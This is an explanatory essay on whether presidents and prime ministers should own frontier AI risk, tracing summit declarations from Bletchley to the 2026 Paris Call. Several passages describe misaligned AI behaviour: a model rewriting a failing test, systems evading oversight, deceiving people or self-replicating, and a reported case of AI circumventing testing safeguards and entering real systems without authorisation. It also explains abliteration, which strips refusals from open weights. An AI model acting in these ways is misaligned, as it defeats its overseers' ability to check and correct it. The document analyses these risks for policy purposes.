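# Whether heads of government should take responsibility for frontier AI risks

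## What would it mean for a head of government to take responsibility for frontier AI risk?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that people build on them. In late 2023 it included OpenAI's GPT-4 and its rivals. By the summer of 2026 it included models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and GPT-4 had long ceased to qualify. A government that takes responsibility for frontier AI risk must therefore deal with a changing set of systems. The risks people usually have in mind are misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when someone deliberately does harm with an AI system, such as by launching a cyberattack or working on a biological weapon. Loss of control is when a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

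Presidents and prime ministers have met about these dangers since November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's press release from the summit, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), described frontier AI as "systems where we face the most urgent and dangerous risks". The 28 countries present and the European Union endorsed a declaration without legal force. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that they had stated a "shared responsibility" to address the risks, but he did not say who in each country would hold it.

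### What a leader can order

A head of government leads a country's executive, as the prime minister does in Britain and Japan, the chancellor in Germany, and the president in the United States and Kenya. France also has a prime minister, but its president leads on foreign and security policy and attends the summits, so it makes sense to include him. Many countries also have a separate head of state with few or no executive powers. King Charles III, for example, opened the Bletchley summit by video and spoke of a "clear imperative" to keep AI safe, but he had no power to order anyone to act on it.

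The chief executive of an AI company has the most direct control and can halt a training run, postpone a release or withdraw a model. But the order binds only one company, and an executive who slows down alone may lose ground to competitors. This is probably part of why the heads of the large AI firms went to the United Nations in September 2026 to ask for regulation of their own products, as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the UN that poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole.

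A regulator has authority over every company in its field, but it can use only the powers that a legislature has given it. It cannot give itself new powers in an emergency or negotiate with a foreign state. AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, generally have even less authority. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street statement from late November or early December 2026, describes the British institute's evaluations as something the government offers to companies.

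A minister controls a department's staff, money and legal powers, but cannot give orders to other departments and keeps the post only as long as the leader wants. Andy Burnham used powers that no minister has when he became British prime minister on 20 July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, he removed the technology secretary, merged her department (which Sunak had created three years earlier) into the business ministry, and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at Cabinet meetings.

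A head of government mostly adds power over other parts of government. When an economics ministry wants data centres and a security service wants restrictions, the leader can settle the dispute. The leader can also call other leaders directly. New laws and new spending still need parliament's approval, and a coalition partner may have to agree. Where the legal powers already exist, using them can affect a company drastically. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with American export controls. A government without jurisdiction over the developer has no such power, whoever leads it.

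### Four senses of responsibility

"The prime minister is responsible for AI risk" can mean that the prime minister has the task of managing the risk, has the power to do so, has to answer for the result, or takes the blame (or faces legal liability) when things go wrong. One person can be responsible in some of these senses and not in others.

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility" using a story about a sea captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of his ship, which is role-responsibility, the duties that come with a position. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility. A court might then hold him responsible for the resulting deaths, which is liability-responsibility. If he turned out to be insane, people would say he was not responsible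 for his actions, because he lacked capacity-responsibility, the ability to understand what one is doing, reason about it and control one's conduct.

Hart's list and the four senses above don't match exactly. His role-responsibility corresponds to the task, and his liability-responsibility to the blame. But his capacity-responsibility concerns a person's mind, while the power a head of government needs depends mostly on the office's legal authority, staff, money and information. Hart treated answering for the result as part of liability rather than as a separate sense, and traced the word "responsible" back to answering a charge. The distinction seems worth keeping in politics, because a prime minister answers questions every week without facing a charge.

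Causal responsibility for frontier AI risk lies largely with people other than heads of government. Companies build the models, and the Bletchley signatories acknowledged that developers have a "particular responsibility" for making them safe. But someone can be responsible for managing a danger they did not cause, as a coastguard is in a storm. The usual argument for giving this task to governments is that their first responsibility is to protect their citizens. *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a March 2026 appeal from The Elders whose signatories include former presidents and prime ministers, makes this argument. Giving the task to the head of government in particular requires a further argument.

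Hart also thought that people use the word "responsibilities" for duties that demand care and attention over a long period, not for short, simple duties to do one thing on one occasion. Signing a summit declaration is a single act, so in Hart's usage a leader who signs one and does nothing further has not acquired a responsibility.

Guide 73 (2009), a vocabulary of risk management from the International Organization for Standardization, defines a risk owner as the "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". This allows the owner to be an organisation, but for heads of government it is more useful to think of the owner as a person, since voters and parliaments can question and remove a person. Either way, the owner needs both authority and accountability, and cases with only one are easy to find.

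Britain's AI Security Institute has been given a task but little power to carry it out. In late November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that on the current course, though this was highly uncertain, AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It could do little about this beyond writing the letter. A junior minister for AI risk who could not overrule the finance ministry would be in much the same position, and would also be blamed for other people's decisions. He would have good reason to keep a careful record of his warnings, but doing so would not reduce the risk.

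The opposite case is a government that has power but doesn't have to explain how it uses it. Fortune reported that the Trump administration spent two months in mid-2026 restricting frontier models and selectively releasing them "with few rules or transparency". The administration had real power, since models went offline, and an American president does answer to voters and Congress in a general way. But if officials never have to say why they held back one model and released another, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision reduced the danger or served some other purpose, and a mistake will probably go uncorrected. The administration may have chosen well every time, but power without explanation still falls short of ownership.

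Accountability here means having to explain one's decisions to someone who can impose consequences. Burnham gave a small example before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the MPs who chair the House of Commons' specialist committees. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that he read out parts of the institute's letter and admitted he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet. The House of Commons can dismiss a prime minister, although the committee alone cannot.

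The fourth sense, blame or liability, is the least settled. A leader who fails to prevent a disaster will rarely face a court for it; the usual penalty is losing office. There is also no settled answer on who should pay for the damage. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the policymakers who joined a meeting called by Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026 promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

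### What people ask of leaders

Campaigners, former leaders and, lately, serving leaders have asked heads of government to do three things: acknowledge the risk publicly, take responsibility for it domestically, and make joint commitments with other leaders. A leader can do any one of these without doing the others.

The campaign group ControlAI makes the first request in an unusually pure form. It wants politicians to commit, alone and together, to treating superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) as a threat of catastrophe and extinction. It proposes a modest method, in which heads of state and technology ministers would put a clear statement to that effect in their next public speeches. Candidates would put it in their manifestos, and the officials who negotiate summit communiqués would press for it there. The proposal responds to one of the main arguments against regulating AI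 companies, which is that Western firms would fall behind those of authoritarian countries. ControlAI hopes public commitments will make it common knowledge (everybody knows it, and knows that the others know it) that the danger is global, giving governments shared ground for further agreements.

ControlAI itself calls this a first step, and it commits a leader to little. A rival government has little reason to change course because of a sentence in a speech, unless the leader's government then gives something up. The request concerns systems that do not yet exist, so a leader could speak frankly about AI-assisted cyberattacks and still not meet it. Burnham partly met it in the Downing Street statement. He warned of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI approaches the ability to build its own successors without human control, but he did not describe this as a threat of extinction.

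Taking responsibility for the risk at home requires more: a named person, a budget and emergency plans. The named person gives a parliament someone to question. The budget pays for specialists and computing power, without which a government has to take the companies' word for what their models can do. The plans set out who may contact a developer in the middle of the night and what that person may order. Britain had some of this in place by December 2026. Burnham had said that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget had put £500 million towards testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. Downing Street gave no breakdown, so the share for frontier models is unclear. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently carried out with the help of AI tools, Burnham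 also ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. That review helps prepare for misuse, but a plan for loss of control would have to specify, among other things, who can order a company to shut a model down.

Joint commitments are for problems no country can manage alone, above all a dangerous model that a company develops in another country. In September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories' requests include common standards, shared reporting of serious incidents and perhaps an international institution that would convene states when models cross capability thresholds, which are defined levels of ability that are supposed to trigger extra safeguards or consultations. The requests are addressed to companies,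 to governments and regional organisations, and to UN member states, and none gives a head of government a personal duty.

The text is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. Macron's meeting in November ended with an appeal that company executives also signed, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions. Burnham wants a further agreement, a "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. All of these are weak on accountability, because nobody can remove twenty leaders for jointly breaking a promise the way a parliament can remove its own prime minister.

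### Who came to the leaders' forums

A head of government's attendance at a summit matters because a minister can endorse a text but cannot, without the leader's backing, promise what other ministries will do about it. Press reports, though, use "world leaders" loosely, including for attendees who are not heads of government.

Bletchley is the clearest case, because few heads of government attended. Eleven days before it began, Bloomberg News' *Sunak's AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported that Joe Biden, Olaf Scholz and Justin Trudeau would stay away. The official photograph, whose caption appears in The Jordan Times' *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023), shows eight people. Sunak, the host, and Giorgia Meloni of Italy are the only heads of government among them, although 28 countries took part. The others are an American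 vice-president, an Australian deputy prime minister, French and German economics ministers, and the heads of the European Commission and the United Nations. Africanews (2023) likewise described Meloni as one of the only world leaders there. Even her meeting with Sunak dealt mainly with the Middle East and migration, according to the Italian government's *President Meloni meets with Prime Minister Sunak at AI Safety Summit* (2023), although she did confirm that AI would be a central theme of Italy's G7 presidency.

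The Hans India's *India AI summit* (2026) put attendance at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 at about 20 heads of state or government and nearly 45 ministers, from more than 110 countries. The figure of 20 is ten times Bletchley's, though it may include ceremonial presidents, whom the report does not count separately. Even if all 20 ran their governments, more than four in five countries did not send their leader. The summit's subject had also widened from "safety" to "impact", so the higher attendance is weak evidence that leaders had become keener to take responsibility for frontier risk. Jackson (2025), in *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*, wrote of leaders from nearly 100 countries at the 2025 summit, but the United States sent its vice-president, China sent a vice-premier, and the British prime minister did not attend.

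| Date | Forum and place | Level of attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Two heads of government in the photograph described by The Jordan Times; otherwise deputies, ministers and heads of international bodies |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, Seoul and online | Leaders' session by video with the G7 countries, South Korea, Singapore and Australia; a separate session for ministers |
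| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | French president and Indian prime minister as hosts; American vice-president and Chinese vice-premier, according to Jackson |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | About 20 heads of state or government and nearly 45 ministers, according to The Hans India |
| 17 June 2026 | G7 summit, Évian | Political leaders in contact with heads of AI companies, according to ABC Color |
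| 21–23 September 2026 | UN week, New York | Joint call with 22 signatories, 14 of them heads of government; AI company chiefs at the UN on 23 September, according to AsiaOne |
| 9 November 2026 | Meeting in Paris and by video | Six to nine heads of government, depending on the account |

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) referred to leaders of more than 20 countries. The list of signatories that the Finnish president's office published on 21 September has 22 names, including the president of the European Commission. The other 21 come from exactly 20 countries, because Finland had two signatories. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. That leaves 14 heads of government and four other heads of state. One could argue for 15 and three, because Kazakhstan has a prime minister but its president dominates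 the executive. Signing also takes less of a leader's time than a meeting does.

The accounts of 9 November are inconsistent. Macron put the number of participants at about fifty, in a post that NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reproduced. ABC Color, citing the French presidency, lists heads of state and government from eight countries besides France: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, also citing the presidency, mentions only "representatives" of Bahrain and Sierra Leone, and lists Finland's prime minister, whereas Libnanews names Finland's president. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) gives the most modest description, that Burnham "joined a call".

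## Which risks have leaders named in their declarations?

Between November 2023 and November 2026, leaders and their ministers agreed on eight texts that deal wholly or partly with frontier AI. All eight can be read in well under an hour, and none is legally binding. Their contents vary. The signatories at Bletchley warned of catastrophe. A little over two years later, a much larger group in New Delhi agreed on a text that did not use the word "risk". By the autumn of 2026, a smaller group was again worried about losing control of AI systems.

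### Who signed, and who stayed out

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024. The New Delhi declaration is the only later one that both the United States and China have endorsed.

Six months later in Seoul, leaders and ministers agreed on separate texts, both of which appear in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea) and the European Union supported the leaders' declaration of 21 May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer statement the next day. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' session but did not join the agreements. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed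 the Bletchley text, are also missing from the ministers' list.

Sources differ on how many signatories the Paris statement of February 2025 had. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 61 nations, but includes the African Union. The list in the Digital Watch Observatory's *AI Action Summit* (2025) has 73 entries. These include 57 states, counting Estonia once although it appears twice, as well as international bodies, research institutes, campaign groups and the AI company Hugging Face. China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

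The two refusals seem to have been for nearly opposite reasons. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended the summit, described both in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (RUSI, 2025), a commentary for a British defence think tank. The British government complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* adds that Britain cited the "national interest", a much vaguer reason.

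The American reasons are less certain. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. Many observers guessed that the statement's language on diversity and inclusivity was one reason. Ó hÉigeartaigh also cited a report in *The Times* that the Americans had wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published statement contains nothing on existential risk, but it refers to the UN several times and includes a paragraph on energy.

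Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused. Comparing the two lists suggests that these may be Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, but a missing name may only mean that a government had not yet signed.

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 drew far more support. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and the UN's fund for agricultural development as endorsers. The countries include the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, and all 28 countries at Bletchley except Nigeria and Türkiye. The Week counted 88 endorsers a few days after the summit, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave 91, so the total apparently grew.

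The G7 summit at Évian in June 2026 covered frontier AI in one paragraph of its economic statement, the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported. The summit produced no declaration on AI alone. The economic statement was one of nine unanimous statements, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, that Emmanuel Macron, the host, went through in his closing remarks (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026)).

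The President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters. Her count is one country too high, probably because she counted Finland twice. She listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent. The call stayed open to other leaders, so later totals may be higher. France's position may cause confusion because the text Macron signed in November cites the call as groundwork for cooperation, which is not an endorsement.

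That November text is the Paris Call, or the Paris Declaration in the Dutch version. Two official lists of its signatories disagree. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names the heads of state or government of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, along with nine companies. The Canadian prime minister's list leaves out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society organisations, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). Canada said it would keep updating its list, so the three governments may have confirmed later. But Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews.

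Neither list includes the American, Chinese or German government, although Germany's chancellor had signed the September call. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but Google, Meta and xAI did not.

### The risks, text by text

The table below covers ten risks and seven occasions. "Central" means that the signatories gave the risk as a main reason to act or attached a commitment to it, and "mentioned" means that they named it only in passing. General words such as "ethical" or "human rights" do not count as naming a risk. A looser standard would change a few absences to mentions, for example by counting "gender equality" in the Paris statement as a reference to bias. The Seoul column combines the leaders' and the ministers' texts.

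| Risk | Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, Feb 2025 | New Delhi, Feb 2026 | Évian G7, June 2026 | Call for Control, Sept 2026 | Paris Call, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Central: "cybersecurity" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned: "cyber expert group" | Mentioned: "unauthorized access to real-world systems" | Central: "cyber and CBRN domains" |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Central: "biotechnology" | Central, ministers only: "chemical or biological weapons" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Central: "CBRN" |
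| Loss of control | Central: "issues of control" | Central, ministers only: "evade human oversight" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Central: "human direction, oversight and control" | Central: "loss of control" |
| Disinformation | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned: "information integrity" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Bias and discrimination | Mentioned: "bias mitigation" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
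| Privacy | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Jobs | Mentioned: "employment" | Mentioned | Central: "future of work" | Central: "reskilling in the age of AI" | Mentioned: "labour markets" | Absent | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Mentioned: "avoiding market concentration" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Unequal access | Mentioned | Central: "digital divides" | Central: "reduce digital divides" | Central: "access to AI resources" | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |
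| Energy use | Absent | Mentioned | Central: "AI and energy" | Central: "growing demands of AI on energy" | Absent | Absent | Absent |

### How a model could help an attacker

Misuse is when a person intends harm and uses a model for some of the skill needed to cause it. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network has to find a weakness in its software, write code that exploits it, and then move between machines unnoticed. Each step takes training, or money to hire people who have it. A model that is good at programming can do part of this work, and can do it against many targets at once.

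Information is only one of the obstacles to making a biological weapon. A person also needs materials, equipment and enough experience to see why a procedure failed. The worry is that a capable model could make up for missing experience by answering follow-up questions and helping to find mistakes. The task would still be hard, but more people could attempt it.

The Bletchley signatories described the risks in general terms. They wrote of "intentional misuse" and said that they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but never used the word "weapon". The ministers in Seoul were much more specific. They wrote that a model would pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. "Meaningfully" presumably excludes a model that only repeats what a search engine would find,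 and "non-state actors" leaves out governments' own weapons programmes. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* put these weapons at the top of its summary. Neither Seoul text mentions cyberattacks, and the signatories gave no reason for the omission.

The leaders then left misuse out of their texts for two years. It returned in a weak form at Évian, where the G7 leaders asked their group of cyber experts to share more information "in light of the recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models". Macron gave a blunter warning in his own remarks, but the other leaders did not put it in writing. He said frontier models needed better regulation to keep them out of the hands of authoritarian regimes or of people who could threaten "our cyber security or our societies".

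The Paris Call lists more types of weapons than were listed in Seoul, naming misuse "in the cyber and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) domains". The signatory companies also acknowledged a more technical problem called abliteration. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run and alter the model. Abliteration edits those weights so that the model no longer refuses dangerous requests. Safeguards that users can remove offer little protection, and nobody can recall weights once they have been widely downloaded. The companies acknowledged "the importance of addressing that risk" while preserving the benefits of open models, but did not commit to any specific action.

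### What Bletchley meant by "issues of control"

The Bletchley signatories named both misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as risks. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people responsible for it want. Misalignment can arise because developers train a model by rewarding results that look right, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The model can learn to do something that earned rewards in training but is not what the developers meant. For instance, a model asked to fix a program that fails a test may rewrite the test instead.

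That is a nuisance if the programmer notices. It becomes an issue of control when the system is capable and independent enough that people notice too late or cannot stop it. The signatories called such issues "unintended" because they can arise without anyone intending harm. One reason they gave for the danger is that the capabilities of these models are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

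The Bletchley Declaration warns of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. No later text repeats the word "catastrophic", and none of the eight texts mentions human extinction. In the RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh credits Bletchley with taking seriously, "at least implicitly", the idea that companies might succeed in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The word "implicitly" is accurate because the declaration never uses the term "artificial general intelligence".

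The Seoul ministerial statement turned the vague phrase about control into a list of behaviours that one could in principle test for: getting round safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, and replicating and adapting without human permission. The ministers wrote of a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight. A model may be able to copy itself to another computer but never do so, or it may keep trying and fail, and a test of ability alone would miss the second case. The ministers also planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris statement does not mention thresholds.

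All of this comes from ministers. The leaders' own declaration, agreed a day earlier, refers to "the broad range of risks from AI" and names no dangerous capability. This may be because leaders often leave detail to ministers. Still, between Bletchley and September 2026, no leader-level text on AI described how a frontier model might escape human control.

The Bletchley text says risks "may arise", and the Seoul text says they "could be posed". The September call returns to the subject and describes such risks as something already observed, stating that "we have seen" capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and getting into real-world systems without authorisation. It does not identify the incidents, so a reader cannot check from the text alone how serious they were or how directly anyone had prompted the behaviour. The call does not mention misuse,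 and the intruder in its examples is the AI system itself, so the table counts cyberattack as only mentioned there.

The Paris Call refers to "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". These are separate causes, since a system that works unsupervised for days can do a lot of damage through an ordinary mistake, while a misaligned system may do very little if a person checks every step. The developers who signed committed to building mechanisms that can shut a model down "during training and internal use" as well as after release. This closes a gap that tests before release would leave open, because a model can get into someone else's network while its developer is still training it. However, the commitment covers only operations within the developer's control, so it would not apply to a copy running elsewhere.

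### The turn to access and growth

The safety paragraph of the 2025 Paris summit's statement names only one specific danger, risks to "information integrity", which the signatories said they would keep addressing. They also commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. France had renamed the event an "action" summit, and its priorities were access, open and trustworthy AI, innovation, work, sustainability and international cooperation. The Week grouped Paris with the earlier, more cautious summits and described India as having "widened the lens" from frontier risks to development, but the Paris statement does not support that grouping.

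A draft had leaked beforehand. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) called it a potential "historic missed opportunity" and quoted Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, who complained that the draft contained "absolutely nothing" about the dangers of superintelligent systems. The final version does not mention those dangers either.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wanted more attention to extreme risks, also found discussion of present harms "notably muted" in Paris, which suggests that leaders had not simply dropped future dangers in favour of present ones. Leaders put much of their energy into investment. Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion fund.

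The New Delhi declaration moved further in the same direction. Its seven themes range from skills and scientific research to energy efficiency, and each comes with a voluntary charter, platform, network or set of principles. The signatories mostly "take note" of these, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging a document without adopting it. On security, they went no further than agreeing that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognising the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration presents even worries about jobs and energy as tasks, such as retraining workers and building more efficient systems, and says almost nothing about who might lose out.

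The text with the most endorsers thus names neither misuse nor loss of control. This probably has more to do with the change of government in Washington than with any general difficulty in getting many governments to agree on worrying language. The United States and China both accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley. The RUSI commentary also describes the Paris summit as an adaptation to new political realities after the American election.

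The G7 leaders at Évian asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's "emerging opportunities and potential risks", especially for the financial sector, productivity and labour markets. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries use advanced American models. Rich countries were seeking access for themselves at Évian, whereas concerns about unequal access in Seoul and New Delhi had mainly been about poorer countries.

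### What the texts leave out

Of the leaders' declarations, only the Bletchley Declaration names bias, which is odd given the summit's reputation for focusing only on distant dangers. The signatories listed fairness, bias mitigation and privacy among issues they considered "critically important", and warned about content made to deceive. But their work programme was about frontier risk, and they gave the other issues one paragraph.

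By the autumn of 2026, no later declaration had included a similar paragraph. Neither the September call nor the Paris Call mentions disinformation, bias, privacy, jobs or energy, partly because both texts are about frontier models and other forums deal with the rest. At Évian, for example, the G7 leaders issued a separate call on protecting children online, and Macron reported that several of them wanted better labelling of AI-generated content. Critics would answer that a risk gets less attention when leaders leave it to another meeting. Whether the narrower focus was justified is a separate dispute.

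Of the eight texts, only the Paris statement of 2025 addresses concentration of power, in the phrase "avoiding market concentration". This covers a company that dominates its market, but not a company that gains influence over a government or a government that uses AI against its opponents. None of the texts mentions sexual deepfakes, fraud or state surveillance by name.

The declarations deliberately exclude military AI. A note at the head of the 2025 Paris statement limits its scope to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The summits therefore covered terrorists' use of frontier models, which leaders discussed at Bletchley and Seoul, but not use by the leaders' own armies.

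### Whom the texts hold responsible

The early declarations place responsibility for safety first on developers. According to the Bletchley Declaration, those building unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for their safety, through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The governments made a weaker commitment themselves, resolving to identify and understand frontier risks and "as appropriate act", which leaves each of them to decide whether action is appropriate. The Seoul leaders also assigned a "particular responsibility" to the companies.

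The ministers in Seoul accepted a larger role for governments than their leaders had. They recognised "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions, and a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of models developed there. They fairly clearly accepted a task, and the few countries where companies build such models have the most to do. The Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi declaration don't assign responsibility for frontier risk to anyone in particular. At Évian the leaders passed the subject to finance ministers, central bankers and cyber experts.

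The September signatories asked companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing". But a company can promise to test its models and later change its mind, and only a law or a regulator with legal powers can make the testing mandatory. Several of the signatories lead governments that could propose such a law, though the call does not commit them to do so.

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the Élysée's website, is the most useful of the declarations on responsibility, but it also states that "no actor", whether a state, a company or an international organisation, "can solely manage all these risks". This is hard to dispute. France cannot inspect a model in California without someone's cooperation, and OpenAI cannot secure a French hospital's computers. It does not follow that nobody can be responsible for a defined part of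 the work, though a leader who wanted to avoid blame could quote the sentence as if it did.

The signatories guarded against this to some extent by affirming "responsibility and accountability for all actors", each according to its role. Developers are to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate and keep the ability to shut down their models. Policy makers are to give whistleblowers safe channels, and they recognise a need for laws that establish who is responsible for large-scale damage. It is less clear who must keep other promises. The signatories wrote, "We commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but "we" includes both the companies that would have to comply and the governments that would have to make them comply.

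Like the September call, the other seven texts give no head of government a personal duty. The gap is clearest in the case of a shutdown. The Paris Call requires a developer to be able to shut down its model, but does not specify who decides whether the model must be shut down if the developer disagrees.

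## Why might the responsibility have to lie with heads of government?

If a government thinks a model is too dangerous to keep running and the developer disagrees, someone has to make the final decision. At the Évian summit in June 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the G7 leaders that it should be them: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" (TAG24, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman urges G7 leaders to "not cede responsibilities"*). He added that technologists know a lot about AI but lack "any special wisdom about humanity".

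Six arguments seem to support giving this responsibility to heads of government. Three of them establish that government has a duty to act: companies have too little reason to pay for safety, rules that bind everyone must be made by elected officials, and states have a legal duty to protect life. A legislature and a competent regulator could carry out that duty with little help from the head of government. The other three apply to the head of government specifically, and concern disputes between departments, promises between states, and emergencies that leave only hours to decide. Advocates rarely separate the two groups, so a good argument for regulation can easily be mistaken for an argument that the leader should be personally responsible.

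### Who makes the case

Rishi Sunak (2023) made an early version of the case in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, six days before the Bletchley summit. He said that since many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of the risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He also said that only nation states have "the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe", though this is a claim about states rather than heads of government in particular. His proposals were modest. He announced a government institute to test models and proposed an international panel of experts, but he refused to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

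The Elders published their declaration on 27 March 2026 with 16 signatories, four of whom had run governments: Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Elbegdorj Tsakhia of Mongolia. Those four know what the office can do, yet the declaration's requests are all addressed to governments and none to leaders personally. The signatories rejected the excuses that technology moves too quickly to regulate, that companies will regulate themselves, and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. Most of their examples were present harms such as mass surveillance, discrimination and data centres' water use. They called biological, chemical and nuclear risks potentially catastrophic but did not mention loss of control, so one can evidently accept that governments have a duty to act without sharing all of Altman's fears.

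Altman repeated his appeal at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, beside Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to AsiaOne. Amodei made more specific requests. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify what models can do, and international reporting of serious incidents.

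A day later, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a tougher list. In *Statement*, its president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies liable for harm and executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, and bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market. Most of these measures are the responsibility of a legislature.

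### What a company has reason to pay for

A developer deciding how much to spend on safety will compare the cost with what it could lose, and it cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a precaution costs C and cuts the chance of a disaster by d. The disaster would cost society L, and the whole company is worth V. Then:

- society gains from the precaution if C is less than d × L;
- the company gains from it only if C is less than d × V.

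If L is much larger than V, many precautions are worth taking although the company has no financial reason to take them.

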